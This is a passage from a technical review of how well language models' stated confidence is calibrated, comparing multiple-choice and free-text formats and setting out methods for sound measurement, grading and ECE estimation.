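Post-training accounts for about 70% of the increase from the first row to the third, and the chat format accounts for the rest. But the base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, even though their letter probabilities on MMLU had an average ECE of only 0.06. A model can therefore have well-calibrated answer probabilities and still state poorly calibrated ones.

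The last two rows compare the same answers with only the apparent author changed. When the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, average confidence was 18 points higher for percentages and 27 points higher for phrases. The study's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for phrases, in percentage points, and some models had much larger gaps. Qwen3 (30B) was 46 points more confident in answers presented as its own, while Llama 3.1 (70B) was only 2.5 points more confident. GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, showed gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

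The model's confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315%, depending on the method, for answers in the assistant's turn, and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce higher totals for the user's turn. The researchers suggest that the model states higher confidence in answers in the assistant's turn because it appears to have written them.

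In ordinary use that would be partly reasonable, because a model writes the answers it rates as likely more often than others. But here the researchers wrote the answers attributed to the model, and three out of four were wrong. The other difference between the prompts is that one uses "your answer" and the other uses "the answer", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the turn from the effect of the pronoun.

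The bias also appears without a list of options. The researchers repeated the test on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU that shows the question and a single answer. The table gives the extra confidence in answers from the assistant's turn, in percentage points, averaged over the six open-weight models.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
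| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

ECE rose along with confidence, by 0.06 to 0.18 on MMLU without options, 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K and 0.06 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA. A bias present in both formats can't by itself explain why calibration differs between them. On MMLU the bias was larger with options for all three methods, so it would tend to make multiple choice look worse calibrated than free text, but Chhikara found the opposite.

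As with P(True), the proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a rating. This cut ECE by more than half for confidence stated in phrases, to below the level of the base models. For percentages, ECE was still 0.43 and the Brier score was 0.35, whereas a model that always answered 25% would have a Brier score of 0.19. Most answers in the test were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence improves the results. On easy questions, where a model's real answers are mostly right, the same change could make it underconfident.

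### Whether the number depends on the answer

A model's stated confidence should depend on the answer it is rating. Seo and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma 2 (9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) the same question with different answers, up to 30 for TriviaQA and four for multiple-choice questions, and comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each confidence level. They measured the difference between each pair of distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The divergence was close to 0 for most pairs, so changing the answer usually had little effect on the model's confidence.

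Similar confidence in two different answers isn't always a fault. A question with four options has six pairs of answers, and in three of them both answers are wrong and deserve similarly low confidence. A second test gives stronger evidence of a fault. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and the models still stated high confidence.

Adding the published net calibration error (average confidence minus accuracy) to the accuracy gives the average confidence before training.

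| Model and test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA (free text) | 75% | 92% | 0.169 | 0.562 | 0.104 | 0.770 |
| Llama, MMLU (options) | 67% | 94% | 0.269 | 0.508 | 0.086 | 0.692 |
| Llama, LogiQA (options) | 39% | 92% | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.230 | 0.579 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA (free text) | 71% | 93% | 0.219 | 0.527 | 0.062 | 0.774 |
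| Gemma, MMLU (options) | 72% | 93% | 0.210 | 0.501 | 0.056 | 0.659 |
| Gemma, LogiQA (options) | 53% | 92% | 0.391 | 0.509 | 0.119 | 0.578 |

Stated confidence stayed between 92% and 94% in both formats, while accuracy ranged from 39% to 75%. Llama had its lowest ECE in free text because TriviaQA was its easiest test. Nearly all the AUROC values were close to chance, so stated confidence hardly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

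ADVICE, the training method in the last two columns, is designed to make the model's confidence depend on its answer. It takes TriviaQA questions that the model gets right and pairs each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Training then pushes the two confidence distributions apart, makes the right answer's average confidence higher, and moves the sum of the two averages toward 1. This needed only one or two thousand examples. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and masking the answer lowered confidence sharply after training. Telling Gemma in the prompt to consider its own answer, without this training, reduced its ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.219 to 0.214.

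Seo and colleagues conclude that models are overconfident mainly because their stated confidence ignores the answer they gave, but the paper's comparison with ConfTuner makes this less certain. ConfTuner is an existing method that trains stated confidence with a form of the Brier score and doesn't target dependence on the answer. With Gemma, it had a higher AUROC than ADVICE, their own method, on both TriviaQA (0.827) and LogiQA (0.714), though ADVICE had a lower ECE on MMLU and LogiQA. Training confidence on whether answers are correct may therefore fix much of the problem, whatever its cause.

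The finding also seems to conflict with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, where the stated confidence depended on something the model computed after answering. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests how both could be true. In its experiments, the internal components that inflate stated confidence respond to the answer the model has chosen, but largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

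### Asking before the model answers

Xu and colleagues tried Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, in which a model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly before a separate prompt asks for the answers. They tested three models on multiple-choice science questions, using high-school and college questions from MMLU and expert-level questions from GPQA. GPT-4o's average ECE on the three GPQA subjects fell from 0.37 with the ordinary prompt to 0.16 with this method.

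The published summary reports a 58% reduction for GPT-4o over all nine combinations of subject and level, but GPT-4o's individual results average 0.232 before and 0.132 after, a reduction of 43%. The published averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to have been swapped, and the 58% reduction is Claude's.

The method made calibration worse on easy questions. A model that lowers its confidence on every question will look better calibrated on hard tests but worse on easy ones. Llama 3 (70B) got 90% of college biology questions right with or without the method, but its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171. Claude's ECE on the same subject rose from 0.042 to 0.171.

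But GPT-4o's free-text results suggest that asking for the estimate first does more than lower confidence across the board. On 100 factual questions from NQ-open, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time. Its average confidence was 77% when it stated the number with its answers and 75% when it gave the estimate before answering. On 100 SimpleQA questions, accuracy was 31% with the ordinary prompt and 36% with the estimate-first prompt, while average confidence was 87% and 25%. The ordinary prompt thus produced higher confidence on the much harder set. With the estimate-first prompt, GPT-4o's average estimate correctly implied that it would get most of the SimpleQA questions wrong, so the model had information about their difficulty that was missing from the confidence it stated with its answers.

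The experiment is small, with only ten estimates per dataset. The published ECE of 0.06 for SimpleQA is impossible if the averages are right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here. Even an ECE of 0.11 would be a large improvement on the 0.56 from the ordinary prompt.

The larger drawback is that ten questions share one estimate, so a user learns that perhaps three of the answers are right, but not which three. Groups of five would have the same problem, and Xu and colleagues found no substantial change when using them.

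### Reward models and confident wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may teach models to state high confidence. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives the same answer a higher score when the stated confidence is higher, the language model can increase its reward by stating higher confidence without changing its answer.

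Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor high stated confidence. They added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score from 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, language models trained with reward models mostly stated confidence at the top of the scale, while their earlier versions used a wider range.

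Later work finds a similar preference in ordinary wording. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes reward models that gave negative scores to hedged statements but scored plain statements above emphatic ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared hedged and plain answers using five reward models. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the models scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 25% to 47% of the time. A correction to the reward models raised this to between 51% and 78%.

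Leng and colleagues propose two remedies of their own. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. On GSM8K this lowered the ECE of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The other removes the confidence from the response, scores what is left, and adjusts the reward:

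$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score without the confidence, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence. A response one point above average with a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8, and a response one point below average loses 0.8. This punishes confident bad answers, but the adjustment is a straight line in $s$. The model earns most by stating 1 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives it no reason to state an honest 0.7.

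Reward models can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the base models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* overstated their confidence without any training with a reward model. A general preference for confident wording also doesn't predict a difference between formats.

### Stated confidence against answer probabilities

The main evidence for asking models to state their confidence in words comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which compared ways of reading confidence from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, often with half the ECE. Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported less favorable results. According to Xu and colleagues, Xiong's team found that models almost always state high confidence, usually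 between 80% and 100%.

These results are compatible. Halving an ECE of 0.40 leaves 0.20, which is a clear improvement but still poor calibration. Tian and colleagues studied models whose post-training had already worsened the calibration of their answer probabilities, so they were comparing stated confidence with a weak baseline.

Even that advantage doesn't hold everywhere. When the six post-trained models rated the same MMLU answers in chat, P(True) had an average ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.61 for percentages. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentages did.

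### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering have more text to base a number on. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence after its answer, on a ten-step scale. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published figures for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical throughout the main results, which looks like a copying error, so the count may not be exact.)

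The free-text tests were TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of factual questions. Both kinds of model had similar accuracy on these tests, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration.

| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | TriviaQA ECE, non-reasoning | TriviaQA ECE, reasoning | NonambigQA ECE, non-reasoning | NonambigQA ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.195 |
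| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.302 | 0.288 |

Reasoning reduced calibration error, but the error was still higher on harder questions. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 73% of TriviaQA questions and 49% of NonambigQA questions correctly, and its ECE was more than four times as high on NonambigQA. It rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

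To find out which parts of the reasoning helped calibration, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model continue from the edited version. Cutting passages that explored alternatives or revised earlier conclusions raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning at all (0.150). Cutting passages that explicitly discussed confidence raised it only to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The model became overconfident overall, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Hedges in the reasoning evidently affect the confidence the model states, separately from its knowledge of the answer.

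Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence depended much less on reasoning in two models that take images as well as text. Hiding up to three quarters of the reasoning lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it returned confidence to its original level or above. The models and tasks differ from those of Yoon and colleagues, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it shows that a model can write out its reasoning and then state a confidence that hardly depends on it. Stated confidence is still unreliable for free-text answers in newer models. GPT-5.4, for example, had an ECE of 0.515 on SimpleQA.

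Yoon and colleagues also used difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The reasoning models had lower Brier scores on all of them, though here they also tended to be more accurate. On the hardest material, stated confidence only weakly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On SuperGPQA questions outside mathematics, AUROC was 0.52 to 0.57 for non-reasoning models and 0.54 to 0.59 for reasoning models.

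In three comparisons, a non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC, and Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answer options. The model tended to state 95% when the answer it had calculated was on the list, and 85% when it had to choose the closest option instead. A calculated answer that is not on the list must be wrong, so the list gives the model a check that free text does not. Confidence of 85% is still far too high after a failed check, but the ten-point drop is enough to raise AUROC.

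## How to measure the change between formats

A sound test asks one model the same questions twice and changes only whether the prompt lists options. It has seven steps:

1. Pick questions that have one clear answer without options. For the multiple-choice version, list the right answer and several distractors in random order.
2. Use the same version of the model, the same sampling settings and the same room for reasoning in both formats.
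3. Ask for confidence in the same words, on the same scale and at the same point in the reply.
4. Grade the free-text answers with a method that people have checked on a sample of them.
5. For each format, report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, AUROC and the share of questions the model left unanswered.
6. Calculate an interval for the difference between the formats by resampling questions.
7. Compare the formats again on groups of questions with equal accuracy.

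Of the experiments described so far, Chhikara's comes closest, but it gives neither average confidence nor AUROC.

### Questions that make sense without options

Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", cannot be answered without their options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) lists other signs that a question depends on its options, such as "EXCEPT", "All of the above" and requests for the option that "best describes" something. If asked for the best description without the options, a model could describe the thing well in its own words and still not match the listed description.

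Removing such questions makes a test much smaller. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (*Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, 2024) had a language model judge which questions from nine benchmarks could stand alone. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, 2025) searched for telltale phrases and also dropped questions that were unfinished sentences. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025) used a model's ratings for one test and human judgment for another.

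| Study | Test | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myrzakhan and colleagues | MMLU | 14,042 | 7,784 |
| Myrzakhan and colleagues | All nine benchmarks | 41,955 | 23,839 |
| Raman and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 7,130 |
| Chandak and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | about 5,500 |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 126 |

Automatic filters that pick out questions that work without options make mistakes in both directions. Myrzakhan and colleagues checked 100 questions that their first filter had kept and 100 that it had rejected. About 5% of the kept questions didn't work without options, and about 40% of the rejected ones did, so they added a second filter to recover some of the rejected questions. Chandak and colleagues had people check 800 MMLU-Pro questions that had passed the model's filter, and only 493 were specific enough and had a single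 right answer.

The remaining questions also cover a different mix of subjects from the full set. Questions with numerical answers are usually kept, while many in law, psychology and history are dropped. Calibration depends on the mix of questions, so free-text results on the remaining half of MMLU-Pro have to be compared with multiple-choice results on the same questions, not with a published ECE for the whole benchmark.

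Chhikara avoided this loss by starting with free-text questions and writing distractors for them, but this can introduce clues to the right option. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. A language model had written many of the distractors in MMLU-Pro. On one chemistry question, the right option was "0" and the nine wrong ones all ended in "J/K".

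That experiment shows how many clues exist. To measure how many an ordinary model uses, researchers can give the tested model the options without the question. Raman and colleagues did this without special training, and Qwen3 (32B) scored 13 points above chance. A paired test should include such a run, because a model that picks the option least like the others may look well calibrated for reasons unrelated to the question.

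### When the model sees the options

A model that reasons before answering can consult the options while it works on the problem, or it can solve the problem first and then look for its answer in the list. Raman and colleagues separated these two uses by having models reason about the question before seeing the options and then choose a letter in a single token. Adding this condition to a calibration test would show whether confidence changes because the options alter the reasoning or because they limit the final choice. The condition works only for models that can answer without further reasoning, since a reasoning model starts working again once it sees the list.

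They also correct the accuracy gain for guessing. With $k$ options, accuracy $A_{MC}$ with options and accuracy $A_{FT}$ without them, the gain beyond guessing is

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

For GPT-4o in Chhikara's experiment, this gives 22 points, the same as the earlier calculation. Raman and colleagues found positive gains for nearly all of their 27 models, but they graded free text with fixed rules instead of a person or a model. Those rules could reject correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which would make the gain from options look larger than it was.

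### The text before the answer

Answer probability is especially sensitive to the prompt. Kim and Kang measured this in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions without options from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions. The models gave a short answer and stated their confidence as a probability in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and recalculated the length-normalized answer probability with different text before the answer.

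| Text before the answer | Average answer probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" in the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

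Most of the change came with the instruction to give only a short guess. This is probably because a model given only a question often starts a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a bare name. The instruction makes a short answer the expected form.

Average ECE was almost the same with the plain question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308). But the average answer probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the plain question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, so underconfidence had become overconfidence of about the same size. Within a single combination, ECE changed by 0.287 on average, rising in some and falling in others. Step 5 includes average confidence because ECE alone would not show the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence.

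The prompt also changed which answers scored higher. AUROC was higher with the original prompt than with the plain question in all 20 combinations, which rescaling alone could not have caused. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than answer probability did with the plain question, but worse than answer probability did with the original prompt. Kim and Kang found similar or larger changes in four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and smaller changes in base models.

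Multiple-choice prompts usually tell the model to reply with only a letter, but free-text prompts often don't ask for a short answer. When the instructions differ in this way, some of the difference in answer probability between formats comes from the instructions instead of the options. Researchers should ask for equally brief answers in both prompts and measure each answer's probability under the prompt that produced it.

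Kim and Kang also gave the models the SciQ and MMLU questions with lettered options. Changing the prompt moved the ECE of the letter's probability by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU for Qwen3.5-9B. The average change over all ten combinations of model and dataset was 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B.

Comparing multiple choice with the 0.287 change in free text makes multiple choice look more stable than it is, because even the plainest multiple-choice prompt already asked for only a letter. The matching free-text comparison starts from the short-guess instruction, and from there ECE changed by 0.113. Multiple choice was still less sensitive for most of the models, but the difference was much smaller than in the first comparison.

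A correction fitted under one prompt also failed under another. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing, step-shaped curve from scores to accuracy. With the plain question, a curve fitted under the same prompt gave a Brier score of 0.196. A curve fitted under the original prompt gave about 0.32, which is 0.124 higher and worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Moving a curve between prompts worsened the Brier score in all 20 combinations and in both directions. Anyone who recalibrates scores has to do so under the prompt that people will use.

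### How little stated confidence responds to the answer

In the same experiment, stated confidence averaged 0.913 on the models' correct answers and 0.813 on their wrong ones. The two averages come from different questions, so they don't show whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. To test that, Kim and Kang put other answers in the model's reply and had the model write only the probability.

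The models gave the right answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. In 46% of these pairs, both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. On questions they had missed, the models gave their own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. They could still state low confidence, giving answers taken from unrelated questions 0.183 on average.

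Wording also affected confidence on TriviaQA, where the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. In the multiple-choice format, the model doesn't choose how the answer is worded, so unusual or awkward options in a paired test could lower its stated confidence for reasons unrelated to format. Writing the correct option in its most common form reduces this risk.

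### Grading errors can create a format effect

Suppose a model answers 60% of free-text questions correctly with an average confidence of 70%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If the grader rejects a tenth of the correct answers, measured accuracy drops to 0.9 × 60% = 54%, and the gap grows to 16 points. Grading multiple-choice answers by comparing letters avoids this error, so a model with identical calibration in both formats would seem six points more overconfident in free text.

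A grader can also accept wrong answers. If it rejects a share $r$ of correct answers and accepts a share $w$ of wrong ones, true accuracy $a$ becomes

$$m = a(1 - r) + (1 - a)w.$$

In the example, if the grader accepted 15% of the wrong answers, measured accuracy would return to 0.60. The gap would be right again, but many individual grades would still be wrong. If the grading errors were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.725. Measured calibration depends on which answers the grader gets wrong, so checking its overall accuracy is not enough.

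Strict text matching can reject correct answers. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset (leaving out TruthfulQA, where exact matches are rare), Kim and Kang found that exact matching cut average measured accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. This made stated confidence look worse calibrated, because it was above accuracy everywhere, but made answer probability with the plain question look better calibrated, because that was mostly below accuracy. Their default rule accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it, which is too lenient for an answer such as "Paris or Lyon" when the reference is "Paris".

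Graders also need a rule for how closely a numerical answer must match the reference. Raman and colleagues round the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gives, while the human graders in Chandak and colleagues' study allowed a relative error of 1%. If the right answer is 1.240, a reply of 1.2 passes under the rounding rule but fails under the 1% rule. A reply of 1.245 fails under the rounding rule but passes under the 1% rule.

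### Model graders

A language model can recognize different wordings of the same answer, and does so much better when it has the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call grading against a reference answer in this way answer matching. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to hard competition problems, for which a rule-based program supplied the true grades. They measured agreement with those grades using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

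| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B), with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks from the listed options | 0.26 |

A very small model with the reference answer graded answers better than a very large one without it. A grader with the reference only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent, instead of solving the problem itself.

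When the tested model judged each option separately, the measured accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a π of 0.43 at that accuracy means the grades disagreed with the true grades on about 28% of the questions. Two methods can give almost the same accuracy while grading different answers as correct, so their calibration scores could differ widely.

Chandak and colleagues had two people grade ordinary-language answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models that graded with the reference answer agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Among graders without the reference answer, over 80% of errors were wrong answers marked correct. Such errors raise measured accuracy and can hide overconfidence.

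The results cover only questions with one right answer. On questions with several, matching against a single reference would reject valid answers, and sampled confidence is already too low on those questions. The study also didn't test replies that hedge between several answers to get past the grader.

A researcher can correct measured accuracy by having people grade some of the same answers. Solving the earlier formula for $a$ gives

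$$a = \frac{m - w}{1 - r - w}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct an estimate for the grader's bias and compute intervals that include the uncertainty in that correction. Ordinary intervals reflect only the number of answers and ignore systematic grading errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the grader's bias was large, while corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time.

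Correcting overall accuracy doesn't correct expected calibration error (ECE), which depends on the accuracy at each level of confidence. If a grader tends to accept confidently worded mistakes, the measured accuracy in the highest-confidence bin will be too high. The human check should therefore include enough answers from every confidence level, and neither the human graders nor the grading model should see the stated confidence.

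### Refusals and unreadable replies

In Chhikara's experiment, models declined to answer far more questions when they were not given options, so how a study handles refusals affects its free-text results much more than its multiple-choice results.

Take 100 free-text questions, of which a model declines 20 and answers 80 with a confidence of 0.8, getting 40 right. There are at least three ways to calculate its ECE:

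- Leaving out the refusals gives an accuracy of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.30.
- Counting each refusal as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gives an ECE of 0.24, because every refusal looks perfectly calibrated.
- If the model also wrote "80%" beside its refusals, counting them as wrong answers at that confidence gives an ECE of 0.40.

Leaving out refusals is the most sensible choice for ECE, since a refusal contains no answer that could be right or wrong. But the model probably declined the hardest questions, so the multiple-choice result has to cover the same 80 questions that the model answered. A second run that tells the model to answer everything would measure its confidence on the rest.

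An evaluation should report the share of refusals alongside the ECE, because declining can be the right behavior. *I-CALM* (2026) studies how to encourage models to abstain based on their confidence. If a model gets better at declining questions it would answer incorrectly, users see fewer errors, but the ECE on its remaining answers may not improve.

Unreadable replies are a separate problem. Kim and Kang dropped replies with no readable answer or probability. This removed about 10% of Ministral-3-8B's replies on TruthfulQA, where long answers often reached the length limit before the model wrote its confidence. When Kim and Kang asked for a percentage instead of a decimal and required a label before it, only 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies qualified. Free-text answers are longer, so they are more likely to be dropped, and the dropped ones may differ from the rest.

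### Bins and chance

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance and every deviation counts as error. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right differs from 0.7 by 0.11 on average. With 100 answers, the average difference is about 0.04. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that chance alone produced an ECE of 0.20 in a group of 25 items.

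Chance can distort a comparison of ECE between formats even when both have the same number of answers. If confidence spreads over ten bins in one format and falls into two in the other, chance adds more to the ECE of the first. Researchers can measure this effect by simulation. For each answer, they draw a random outcome that is right with a probability equal to the answer's confidence, then calculate the ECE of the simulated outcomes. Repeating this many times shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get with those confidence scores.

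Bins that are too wide cause the opposite problem, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. The edges of the bins also matter. Models mostly state multiples of 5, according to work by Xiong and colleagues cited in *Hearsay or Fact?*, so their answers can fall exactly on an edge. Kim and Kang group an answer at exactly 0.90 with those at 0.95, while *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) groups it with those at 0.85. When a model uses only a few numbers, giving each number its own bin avoids having to make this choice.

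Continuous scores can be evaluated without a fixed number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction from some answers and measures how much it helps on others. A poor correction can only make the estimated error too small, while chance tends to make ordinary ECE too large, so using both gives a rough range. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias from binning becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

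With hundreds of answers, the choice of estimator and number of bins usually matters less than the prompt. When Kim and Kang tried three other estimators, the gap between stated confidence and answer probability changed by at most 0.027 on average, compared with 0.287 when they changed the prompt. Using anywhere from 5 to 50 bins didn't change how often the prompt determined which of the two was better.

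AUROC is needed alongside ECE because ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever bins are used. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found nearly the same ECE for the stated confidence of GPT-4o (0.234) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.235), but Gemini's AUROC was 0.812 and GPT-4o's was 0.522. GPT-4o stated 99.5% confidence on average, and its AUROC was so low that its stated confidence was nearly useless for choosing which answers to check.

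### Intervals for the difference

Kim and Kang use a paired bootstrap to calculate an interval for the difference between two scores. They draw a random sample of answers with replacement, calculate both scores on that sample, record the difference, and repeat this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences. A comparison between formats should draw questions, each with its answers in both formats.

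Pairing a model's two answers to each question makes the measured change more precise. Suppose a model gets 60% of 500 questions right without options and 80% with them, and 3% are right without options but wrong with them. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 points if the calculation uses the pairs and 2.8 points if it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

### Comparing at equal accuracy

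Even in a test that follows all of these rules, a difference in difficulty could look like a format effect, because uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* warns.

Comparing average confidence on groups of questions that the model gets right equally often separates the effect of the format from the effect of difficulty. The group with answer options will contain harder questions than the group without them. If the model is right 70% of the time in both groups but states an average confidence of 78% with options and 86% without, removing the options adds eight points of overconfidence beyond its effect on difficulty. If the model states the same confidence in both, difficulty explains the whole change between formats.

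The researcher can't sort the questions by the same answers used to measure accuracy, because a question the model got right by luck would count as easy. One solution is to ask each question ten times in each format, then use five answers to sort the questions and the other five to measure accuracy and confidence. The groups of questions should also cover similar subjects.

Some free-text questions can't be matched with multiple-choice questions of similar accuracy. Blind guessing among four options already gives 25%, so free-text questions with an accuracy of 5% have few multiple-choice equivalents. For small models on SimpleQA, matching by accuracy would exclude most of the test.

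### Long answers with many claims

Suppose a model writes a short biography with ten factual claims, nine of them true, and states 90% confidence. A strict grader would call the answer wrong and a lenient one would call it right. Neither grade shows that the stated confidence matched the share of claims that were true.

Researchers therefore attach confidence to smaller units. According to *LoVeC* (2025), these can be single claims, sentences or whole answers. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model writes its answer as a list of claims with a confidence for each, so the doubtful ones can be removed and the rest kept.

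*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) scores the individual claims in a finished answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the text into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone. Another model, a search of stored documents or a web search then checks each claim, and the system turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust these scores with a correction fitted on separate data, and take their mean or minimum if a user needs a single number. The user can then accept the answer, reject it, look for evidence on the weak claims or pass the answer to a person.

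When the confidences of an answer's claims are well calibrated, their mean is the expected share of true claims, and their minimum is an upper limit on the chance that all the claims are true. For three claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the mean is about 0.82. The chance that all three are true is at most 0.60 and could be as low as 0.45, depending on whether the errors tend to occur together. A user who takes the mean as the chance that the answer contains no errors will be overconfident even though every claim is calibrated.

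Claim-level ECE also isn't directly comparable with multiple-choice ECE, which covers one decision per question. A long answer can include many easy claims that improve its score without helping to answer the question. For a paired test, the researcher can pick out the claim that answers the question and compare the model's confidence in it with its confidence in the chosen option. The remaining claims need a separate analysis, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole answers. A model that confuses two people may get every claim in a biography wrong, so ten claims from one answer provide much less evidence than ten claims from ten answers.

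## Why confident errors are a safety hazard

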